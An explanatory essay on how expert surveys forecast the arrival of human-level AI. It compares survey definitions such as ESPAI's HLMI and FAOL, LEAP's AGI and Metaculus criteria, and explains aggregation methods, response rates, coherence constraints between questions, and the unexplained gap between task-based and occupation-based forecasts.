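# Using expert surveys to forecast AI when their questions use different criteria

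## What AI expert surveys ask and how a headline date is produced

In an expert survey on AI, people who know the field estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, or how probable some outcome is. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research project AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, has 20 surveys on the timing of human-level AI. The oldest dates from 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists. Their median answer (the middle one when all are put in order) was fifty years away, in 2022. Twelve of the surveys yield a median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and those dates range from 2035 to 2074. To get that range, AI Impacts had to treat several meanings of "human-level AI" as one.

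The headline date depends heavily on how a question defines its milestone. In December 2024, AI Impacts carried out the latest round of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. One question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2042. Another question asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers reached 50% in 2098. Both figures come from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.hu, which dates the release of the results to September 2026. A newspaper could report either date as the year in which AI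 researchers expect machines to overtake people without misquoting the survey.

### Who answers

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. Two other surveys often appear alongside ESPAI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. The table combines AI Impacts' list, Portfolio.hu's figures for 2024, and the totals in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

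| Survey | People asked | When | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2012 | 43 | 49% |
| Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of the AGI-12 conferences on artificial general intelligence and its impacts | 2012 | 72 | 65% |
| Müller and Bostrom | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2013 | 26 | 10% |
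| Müller and Bostrom | "Top 100" AI researchers | 2013 | 29 | 29% |
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2015 | 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2018 | 2019 | 296 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2021 | June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors of 2022 at six venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors of 2023 at six venues | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

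Published sample sizes for the same survey can differ because they count different groups. For the 2023 round, the paper gives 2,778 respondents, while AI Impacts' list gives 1,714 because it includes only those who answered the HLMI question. For 2024, Portfolio.hu reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The 10% response rate is based on the replies before that removal. AI Impacts' notice of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also gives the 1,580 figure and describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. This is wrong, because the 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

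Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from four small samples. AI Impacts suspects that people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a label with no agreed criteria) lean towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to choose such work. The answers fit that suspicion. The median 50% date was 2040 among attendees of the AGI conference, 2048 among those of the philosophy and theory conference, and 2050 in each of the other two groups. (AI Impacts also lists 2040 for the "Top 100" researchers, but in Müller and Bostrom's paper that is the median of all four groups combined.) The gap is only about a decade, though, and one group had 29 people and another 26, so a handful of different replies could have shifted either median.

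ESPAI's response rate has fallen in every round. In its methods *FAQ* (2025), AI Impacts defends the 15% rate of 2023 by citing Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, where the median response rate was 26% but a survey with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A low rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked up the backgrounds of people who had not replied in 2023. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia took part at about 84% of it, and as a group they expected HLMI earlier, so fuller participation from them would have made the forecast date earlier. This is decent evidence against a large demographic bias,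 though it comes from the people who run the survey, and a person's gender or university is only a rough guide to how they would have answered.

According to Portfolio.hu, the survey's organizers think the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old by the time they were published.

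Three other sources do not survey a fresh list of authors, so they have no direct counterpart to the response rates in the table. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, forecast and debate catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP surveys a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, as well as members of the public, in waves that include new and repeated questions. The institute's post *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports on the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, much more recently than any round of ESPAI. Metaculus is a website where anyone who registers can post a forecast and revise it later. It is not an expert survey, but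 people often compare its dates with those from the surveys.

### From one answer to a 50% date

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts kept the questionnaire short by sending most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the respondents. That is why 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and only 774 answered the FAOL question. Skipped questions don't explain the gap, since on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

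Half of the respondents used the fixed-probabilities format, in which they gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The other half used the fixed-years format, in which they gave the chance that the event would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person used the same format throughout. In both formats, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single date.

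Next, Grace and colleagues draw a curve for each respondent. A probability curve (in statistics, a cumulative distribution function) has years along the bottom, and its height at any year is the chance that the event has happened by then. It can only rise or stay level. Three dots leave most of it open, so the researchers fill in the rest with a gamma distribution, a standard family of smooth curves that start from zero at the time of the survey:

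$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

Here $t$ is the number of years from the survey, $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. Fitting means choosing $k$ and $\theta$ so that the curve is as close as possible to the three dots. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve will usually miss some of the dots slightly. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so the fitted curve implies that the event will eventually happen, even when the respondent thinks it may well never happen.

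The last step is to combine the curves. For every year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of the individual heights, that is, their sum divided by the number of respondents:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

This mean curve is the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining involve judgement calls. Different choices at either step can produce a different date from the same questionnaires.

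To illustrate the difference, suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla answer in the fixed-years format. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their answers lie exactly on gamma curves with shape $k=1$, where the chance after $t$ years is $1-2^{-t/m}$ and $m$ is the number of years until that chance reaches 50%.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
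| Ana | 50% | 75% | 97% | 10 |
| Ben | 29% | 50% | 82% | 20 |
| Carla | 7% | 13% | 29% | 100 |
| Mean curve | 29% | 46% | 69% | 23 |

These three people's answers give different dates for the event, depending on how they are combined. The median of their 50% dates is 20 years from now, which is Ben's answer. The mean of those dates is 43 years, because Carla's 100 raises it. ESPAI's method gives 23 years, when the mean curve crosses 50%. All three are correct summaries, and any of them could appear in a headline as what "experts expect". An outlier affects them differently. If Carla changes her 100 years to 200, the median stays at 20 and the mean of the dates rises to 77, while the mean curve crosses 50% only two or three years later than before.

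Ana reaches 90% after 33 years and Ben after 66, but the mean curve takes about 175 years because it can't reach 90% until Carla's probability is also high. Real results are similarly lopsided. In AI Impacts' list, the 2023 forecast for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027, 50% in 2047 and 90% in 2186, so it takes 24 years to reach 50% and another 139 to reach 90%. Quoting only "2047" leaves out both the 10% chance that respondents gave to HLMI arriving within about four years and the very long tail after 2047.

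That tail is one sign of spread, which has two sources. Ana is unsure about her own date, so her curve takes more than thirty years to go from 10% to 90%. Ana and Carla also disagree with each other. The mean curve blends the two sources, so a reader cannot tell from its slope alone how much of the spread comes from each. The confidence interval, the narrow band often drawn around such a curve, shows how precisely the survey has estimated the average view of the people it sampled, and measures neither source of spread. Grace and colleagues note that their band for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

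Another reason to give small shifts in a headline date little weight is that reports of the same survey can differ by a year. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first account of the 2022 round, put the HLMI date at 2059, while the later journal paper put it at 2060.

### Where two headline dates can differ

Two such dates can disagree because the surveys differ in the event they describe, the form of the answer, the assumptions or the people asked. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to imagine machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents may give a year for a fixed probability or a probability for a fixed year. In a few older surveys they simply named a date, which leaves it unclear what probability they had in mind. ESPAI's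 HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes any war or collapse that would hold research back, but its FAOL question does not. Respondents also differ by field, employer and where they studied. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. But AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to the HLMI or FAOL question, so differences between the people asked can explain very little of the 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098.

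## Comparing the events that the questions define

Researchers have used the abbreviation HLMI for at least three different events. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) introduced its version of the term to avoid the associations of existing ones. AI Impacts kept the label for ESPAI but set a stricter criterion. Zhang's team then used it for both "high-level" and "human-level" machine intelligence, which had different criteria. Since the label doesn't identify the event, a comparison has to start from the wording that respondents saw.

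### The criteria, question by question

Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They later conceded that it might have been better to specify "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. Suppose machines can do the six smallest of a country's ten professions, and those six employ a fifth of the workforce. The machines would meet the definition under the first reading but not the second. One expert also wrote back that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was, though they did answer in the end.

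Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) started from this definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first ESPAI round. They raised the threshold from "most human professions" to "every task", which machines must do "better and more cheaply than human workers". In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". They did not specify whether machines must do better than the average worker or the best one, and years might pass between the two.

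For FAOL, AI Impacts kept the same two instructions but asked about whole occupations. FAOL arrives when, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ...". Because the wording requires only that the machines "could be built", FAOL could be true of a world in which nobody had built most of them and everybody still worked. ESPAI's narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, count as "feasible" only if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve them within a year if it chose to. The printed wording of HLMI and FAOL has no such time limit.

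*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked its main sample about human-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". This definition specifies which worker machines must beat but sets no cost limit, so a machine that outdoes the median accountant at ten times the price would count. The survey also returned to people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 and gave them the 2016 ESPAI wording.

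LEAP's AGI question, set out in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, is about a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (one better than 90% of their colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labor. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it doesn't rise if workers later improve with the help of AI. A majority of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. Zhang and colleagues use a 90% threshold too, but they apply it to all tasks pooled together rather than to each occupation, so a system could meet it without being able to do any of the tasks in a particular profession.

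Metaculus defines its events by lists of tests instead of jobs. A copy of its question on the "first general AI system" at Longterm Wiki defines the AI as "a single unified software system" that meets every criterion on a list. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to trip it up and tell it from a person. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions from many subjects and on programming problems at the level of a job interview. The tests for "weakly general AI" are easier. They are a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. Because the harder list doesn't include all the easier tests, the "first general AI system" could in principle arrive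 before "weakly general AI", for example if it had never learned Montezuma's Revenge, though this is unlikely.

A forecasting question based on a test is more exact than one based on a job description only if it also specifies the test conditions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If a forecasting question had set a threshold of 90% on this benchmark without specifying the software, both "yes" and "no" would have been defensible answers.

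The table breaks all seven events down in the same way.

| Question | Tasks or occupations, and how many | Physical work | Human standard | Cost limit | What must exist | One system or many | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | "Most" professions | Not specified | At least as good as a typical human | None | A system with the ability | One | Nobody named |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | Included | Better than "human workers" | Cheaper than people | Feasibility is enough | Many allowed | Nobody named |
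| ESPAI, FAOL | All occupations | Included | Better than "human workers" | Cheaper than people | Machines that people could build | Many allowed | Nobody named |
| Zhang and colleagues, human-level | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, pooled | Included | Better than the median paid worker | None | Machines with the ability | Many allowed | Nobody named |
| LEAP, AGI | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Better than the 90th percentile | Up to five times human labor | A product on the market | One | Majority of the panel |
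| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Four tests | Excluded | Set by each test | None | A tested and announced system | One | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Four tests | Included (model car) | Set by each test | None | A tested and announced system | One | Metaculus |

Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI requires a single system, but ESPAI's does not. A warehouse full of specialized machines, each better and cheaper than people at one task, could therefore meet ESPAI's definition. It would meet Müller and Bostrom's only if the warehouse counted as one machine. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their ESPAI definition was the more demanding. That is right for tasks, performance and cost, but Müller and Bostrom's is stricter about the number of systems. The difference is probably small in practice, because most people would see a program that passes each job to the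 right specialized machine as a single system.

### Summaries that change the criteria

A paraphrase can turn one event into another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". AI Impacts told its respondents the opposite. Anyone who relies on the RAND review will naturally put FAOL's late date down to the years that firms need to adopt new machines, and nothing in the question supports that. (According to the review's own preface, language models did the primary drafting, and researchers directed the work and checked the facts.)

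Survey authors also summarize their own questions in ways that change the criteria. The abstract of the 2017 ESPAI paper reports the FAOL forecast as a 50% chance "of automating all human jobs in 120 years", which sounds like people losing their jobs rather than machines becoming possible to build. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues describes machines that can do every or almost every task humans can do today, but omits the 90% threshold, economic relevance and the median worker. A footnote in the LEAP organizers' post defines AGI by "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the top human is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote also omits the cost limit. The main text is the better guide because it gives detailed criteria and ties them to the question. The footnote is probably just a loose summary, but a journalist who copied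 it would report a different event.

### When one date cannot come before another

Suppose that event A cannot happen without event B. Machines cannot do every task, for instance, without doing most of them. Then for any year $t$:

$$P(A \text{ by } t)\le P(B \text{ by } t)$$

Every future in which A has happened by 2040 is also a future in which B has happened by 2040, and there may be further futures with B alone. In symbols:

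$$P(B \text{ by } t)=P(A \text{ by } t)+P(B \text{ but not } A \text{ by } t)$$

The last term can't be negative, so A's probability curve never rises above B's. The median date, when the curve reaches 50%, therefore can't be earlier for A, the stricter question, than for B. The same holds for the 10% and 90% dates.

This rule holds for a coherent forecaster, someone whose probabilities don't contradict one another. It also holds for a group's average forecasts if each member is coherent and the same people answer both questions, because averaging keeps the curves in the same order. If a survey gives the two questions to random halves of a sample, the rule should hold apart from chance differences between the halves.

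The rule can order ESPAI's HLMI and Zhang and colleagues' human-level machine intelligence, because a world with HLMI meets every condition in Zhang and colleagues' row of the table. Machines in that world do every task, so they do more than 90% of the economically relevant ones, including physical work. They do them better than human workers, which on any sensible reading includes the median worker. They also do them more cheaply, which Zhang and colleagues didn't ask for, and both questions allow many machines.

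Two details make the comparison slightly inexact. ESPAI's respondents may ignore parts of tasks where being human is an advantage, but that matters only if those parts affect about a tenth of economically relevant tasks. Also, HLMI could be feasible shortly before anyone has built the machines, while Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that can do the work. Neither detail is likely to change a forecast date by much. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should therefore give human-level machine intelligence at least a 50% chance by then, if both forecasts assume that science continues without major disruption.

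A strict question can thus be useful to people who care about a looser event. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. ESPAI's HLMI implies AGI in this sense, so if the 2024 respondents' forecasts are coherent, their 50% date for AGI is 2042 at the latest.

The rule can't be used to order the 2042 date for HLMI and LEAP's 2050 date for AGI, the two dates that a reader in 2026 is most likely to compare, because either event could happen without the other. HLMI is stricter in covering physical work and every task, and in requiring a lower price. LEAP's later date would be puzzling if HLMI were stricter in every respect, but only LEAP's AGI has to be on the market. If any firm could rent an AI that outdid the best lawyers, accountants and programmers, but no robot could install the wiring in a house,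 LEAP's AGI would have arrived (once the panel agreed) and HLMI would not. If a government built cheap machines for every task, including house wiring, and kept them to itself, HLMI would have arrived but LEAP's AGI would not, because nobody could buy the machines.

Each event can happen without the other, so a forecaster can coherently put either one first. The same check works for any two questions. If a world with A but not B and a world with B but not A both make sense, the definitions alone don't determine the order. Still, an AI that masters office work before robots master wiring seems much more likely than a secret fleet of machines that can do everything. That would lead one to expect LEAP's date to be the earlier of the two, but it is eight years later. This is a reason to look closely at who answered and how the organizers asked the question, though it doesn't show that anyone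 made a mistake.

### What the order leaves open

The rule gives the order of two dates but not the distance between them. A forecaster who expects HLMI in 2042 can expect human-level machine intelligence in 2041 or in 2028 without breaking it. Researchers have to ask about the distance separately, as Müller and Bostrom did for another pair of events. They told respondents to assume that HLMI (in their sense) exists, and asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years. Two groups given the same definitions disagreed widely about the distance. For 30 years, the median was 90% among attendees of the AGI conferences and 50% among the "Top 100" researchers.

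The rule also doesn't apply when different people answer in different years. Zhang and colleagues' main sample, surveyed mostly in 2019, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. ESPAI's 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. ESPAI's event is the stricter one, but its date is 18 years earlier. This isn't a contradiction, because opinion changed between the surveys. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five types of expert, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years.

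Differences between people can also be larger than any plausible effect of the definition. In the 2016 ESPAI, for example, respondents educated in Asia forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those educated in North America forecast the same chance within 74 years, although both groups answered the same question in the same weeks. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

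If two surveys share a nearly identical question, the answers give some idea of whether their respondents think alike. In 2017, Grace and colleagues compared ESPAI with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that included an almost identical HLMI question. The median 50% date was 2057 among the machine learning researchers in ESPAI, 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. These dates are close enough to make a comparison of the groups' other answers reasonable, although Grace and colleagues point out that groups that agree about HLMI may still differ on other topics.

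Which survey gives the earlier date can also depend on how researchers summarize the answers. Grace and colleagues expected earlier surveys to give earlier dates, other things being equal, because their definitions were less demanding. Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 fits this, since the 2016 round of ESPAI put HLMI at 2061. But the mean of the same responses is 2081, which is later than ESPAI's date. The two surveys used different summaries as well as different definitions, so the 21-year gap between 2040 and 2061 doesn't measure the effect of the stricter criteria.

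A changed definition can hide a change in opinion. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 answers with their own method and got 2058 for HLMI as defined in that survey, against 2060 for human-level machine intelligence as defined in their 2019 survey's main sample. They took this as a sign of stable opinion, but the 2019 definition was looser. If researchers had kept the same views, the 2019 date should have been earlier, unless they expected the two events to happen at almost the same time. Among the 49 people whose answers Zhang and colleagues could match, and who had the strict wording both times, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift is not statistically significant. Both results would fit researchers having become somewhat more cautious between 2016 and 2019, but they would also fit respondents paying little attention to the exact criteria.

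That second possibility matters even within a single survey, because the rule describes how coherent people answer, and respondents may not be coherent. In every round of ESPAI, the forecast date for FAOL has been decades later than the one for HLMI, although their definitions are very similar.

### When the criteria are loose

In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

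Most of this definition's row in the table above would be blank. "A wide range" could mean twenty tasks or twenty thousand, and the definition sets no cost limit or acceptable failure rate and names no judge. Two researchers could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether AGI exists. One may answer that it does because the chatbot writes code, translates and drafts contracts, while the other may answer that it doesn't because the chatbot gets lost on long projects. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, takes the "already exists" answers as a sign of disagreement about what AGI means. That seems right, though Cybernews did supply a definition, which was too loose to settle the matter.

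The timing may also have played a part. A few weeks earlier, in September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had spoken of "the AGI era". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

The 22.3% represents 23 of Cybernews's 103 respondents and is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from all AI researchers, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. According to Playtech, the survey ran online from 1 to 9 October, and respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints. It also says that 43.7% of them came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how Cybernews found these people, how many it invited or whether it paid them. Without a response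 rate, readers cannot tell whether researchers with strong views about AGI were more likely to take part. A very large number of people have contributed to an AI preprint, and they are a much less clearly defined population than the researchers ESPAI surveyed, who had published at six named venues.

A further 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. If everyone else counts as later, the median respondent expected it in three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. LEAP's experts, with their far stricter criteria, had a median of 2050 in the spring. A later date is consistent with stricter criteria, since a system that met LEAP's would almost certainly meet Cybernews's as well. But the two surveys also had different respondents and different forms of answer, and they took place five months apart, so the gap of about two decades can't be attributed entirely to the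 definitions.

Cybernews also asked about artificial superintelligence, a system that would considerably surpass the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Comparing these answers with the AGI answers is safer than comparing different surveys, because both come from one survey in one week. A superintelligence would also meet Cybernews's definition of AGI, or very nearly. Raising the standard from a well-trained person to well beyond the best experts cut the number who thought such a system already exists from 23 to about 6 (5.9% of respondents).

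## Measuring what wording alone does: all tasks against all occupations

Two surveys can produce different forecasts because of their wording, their timing or the people they asked, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Larger samples would make each forecast more precise but wouldn't show why the two differ.

In a split sample, the organizers write two versions of a question and randomly assign each respondent one of them. Both groups come from the same mailing list and answer in the same weeks. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers comes from the versions or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow.

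In symbols, let $T_i(t)$ be the probability that respondent $i$ would give for machines doing all tasks within $t$ years, and $O_i(t)$ the probability that the same person would give for all occupations. The average effect of switching versions is

$$\Delta(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(T_i(t)-O_i(t)\bigr)$$

Nobody can calculate the bracketed difference for any one person, because each person answers only one version. But each group is a random sample of all $n$ respondents, so the mean of $T$ in one group minus the mean of $O$ in the other estimates $\Delta(t)$ without bias. ESPAI's aggregate forecast is a group mean of this kind.

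A split sample measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the versions. If both a definition and the questions before it differ, the estimate can't separate their effects.

AI Impacts splits its sample between differently worded questions on several topics, to check whether seemingly unimportant wording choices change the answers. The wording did change the answers in early rounds, so AI Impacts has kept all the versions in later ones.

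### Four rounds of the experiment

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents the HLMI question and a subset the FAOL question. They described FAOL as "a logically similar question that emphasized consequences for employment". Later rounds repeated the experiment with almost the same wording. In the 2023 round, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

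The HLMI respondents read the definition and the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. The FAOL respondents first estimated when machines could take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they estimated the date of FAOL. Grace and colleagues turned the HLMI and FAOL answers into mean curves in the same way.

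| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Years ahead (HLMI, FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 45, 122 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38, 142 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24, 93 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18, 74 | 56 years |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.hu. Some of the older dates vary slightly between publications. Grace and colleagues attribute the change in the 2022 HLMI date, from 2059 to 2060, to small changes in their code and data cleaning. Their later paper also gives 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 round, although 122 years from 2016 would be 2138. These differences are negligible next to the gaps of 56 to 104 years between the HLMI and FAOL dates. In every round, FAOL was between 2.7 and 4.1 times as far away as HLMI.

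The gap is already present in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulated before any curve fitting, so the fitting alone doesn't explain it. This check matters because half of the FAOL respondents used the fixed-years format and never gave a probability for anything more than 50 years ahead. For them, the probabilities from there to 2116 come entirely from the fitted curves.

| Raw answers, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
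|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance (median answer) | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years (mean answer) | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Chance within 20 years (mean answer) | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Chance within the longest period offered (mean answer) | 54.6% in 40 years | 24.7% in 50 years |

In the last row, respondents gave HLMI more than twice the probability they gave FAOL, even though HLMI's period was ten years shorter. The gap between the two doesn't depend on the curves, unlike the exact year 2116, which deserves little trust.

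Nor can the luck of the draw explain it. Answers between 0% and 100% have a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points. If half of each sample used the fixed-years format, the groups had about 857 and 387 people, and the standard error of the difference between their means (the typical size of a chance difference) is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{857}+\frac{0.5^2}{387}}\approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. The difference at 20 years is 22 points.

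The 2016 gap between the two wordings is also larger than the 44-year difference in HLMI forecasts that year between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America. Asking about occupations instead of tasks raised the forecast from 30 to 104 years among respondents educated in Asia, and from 74 to 169 years among those educated in North America.

### Why FAOL should not come later

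The gap is notable because the definitions seem to imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Suppose machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, and explaining the outcome to the family. If machines can do each of these better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's whole job better and more cheaply, and the same goes for every other occupation. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, which makes HLMI the stricter question, if anything.

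Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, so they should have given FAOL at least 50% by then. They gave it less than 20%, since the FAOL curve in Adamczewski's recalculation doesn't reach 20% until 2051. The answers could have been coherent if they had put FAOL seventy years before HLMI.

A job may be more than the sum of its tasks, but coordinating those tasks is itself something people do for pay, so HLMI requires machines that can do it. If there were a machine for everything a nurse does but no way to make those machines work together on a ward, we wouldn't have HLMI. Grace and colleagues argue that HLMI would either imply FAOL or suggest that it is close. They call their result surprising and write that they don't know what accounts for it. According to Portfolio.hu, the organizers still didn't know the cause after the 2024 round, though they thought that differences in definition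 and wording might contribute.

### What people take a task to be

Respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. "Task" suggests something short with clear instructions, like folding laundry, while a job also includes noticing what needs doing and being responsible for the result.

The forecasts for particular tasks fit this idea. In 2023, the hardest tasks on ESPAI's list included wiring a new house (17 years away), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19), proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish (22) and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics (27). HLMI, at 24 years, falls among them. Respondents may have taken "every task" to mean everything of roughly this kind. (Strictly, the open problem shouldn't come after HLMI either, though one could argue that a problem nobody has solved isn't yet a task for human workers.)

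In 2016, the forecast for automating the work of an AI researcher was 80 years among respondents educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, compared with 45 years for HLMI in the whole sample. The expected order therefore breaks even for a single occupation, so the word "all" in "all occupations" can't be the only cause.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people count physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. FAOL would then have to wait for robots while HLMI would not. This probably explains little. AI research hardly needs a robot, and it got one of the latest dates. The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last also point away from manual work. The most common category in 2023 was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners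 with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. If a lack of robots were delaying FAOL, one would expect plumbers and electricians near the top. (The question about AI researchers may have put computing jobs in people's minds, so the ranking is weak evidence by itself.)

### Questions about jobs, and the name "full automation"

The questions that precede FAOL may have led respondents to give it a later date. Someone who has just named a job that will be among the last to be automated, and dated it to 2090, can hardly date FAOL to 2060. HLMI respondents don't have to look for the hardest case, and may answer from a general impression of progress. This would be a wording effect in the strict sense, because the event is the same and only the way respondents reach their answer differs. It still wouldn't show which answer is better, since thinking of hard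 cases may correct careless optimism or may make people dwell on a few unusual jobs.

Naming a final occupation can't be the whole cause, though. If the questions came in the same order in 2016 as in 2023, respondents estimated when the AI researcher's job would be automated before they had to name a final occupation, and that date was already later than the one for HLMI. Everyone who answered about FAOL went through the whole series of questions, so we can't tell from the existing data what they would have answered without it.

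The milestone's name, "full automation of labor", may also have misled respondents by suggesting a world without jobs. Some may have estimated when that world would arrive instead of when machines *could* do the jobs. Sarma and colleagues made the same mistake in their review. Grace and colleagues also list it among the possibilities that occurred to them from testing the questions, when people took the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant.

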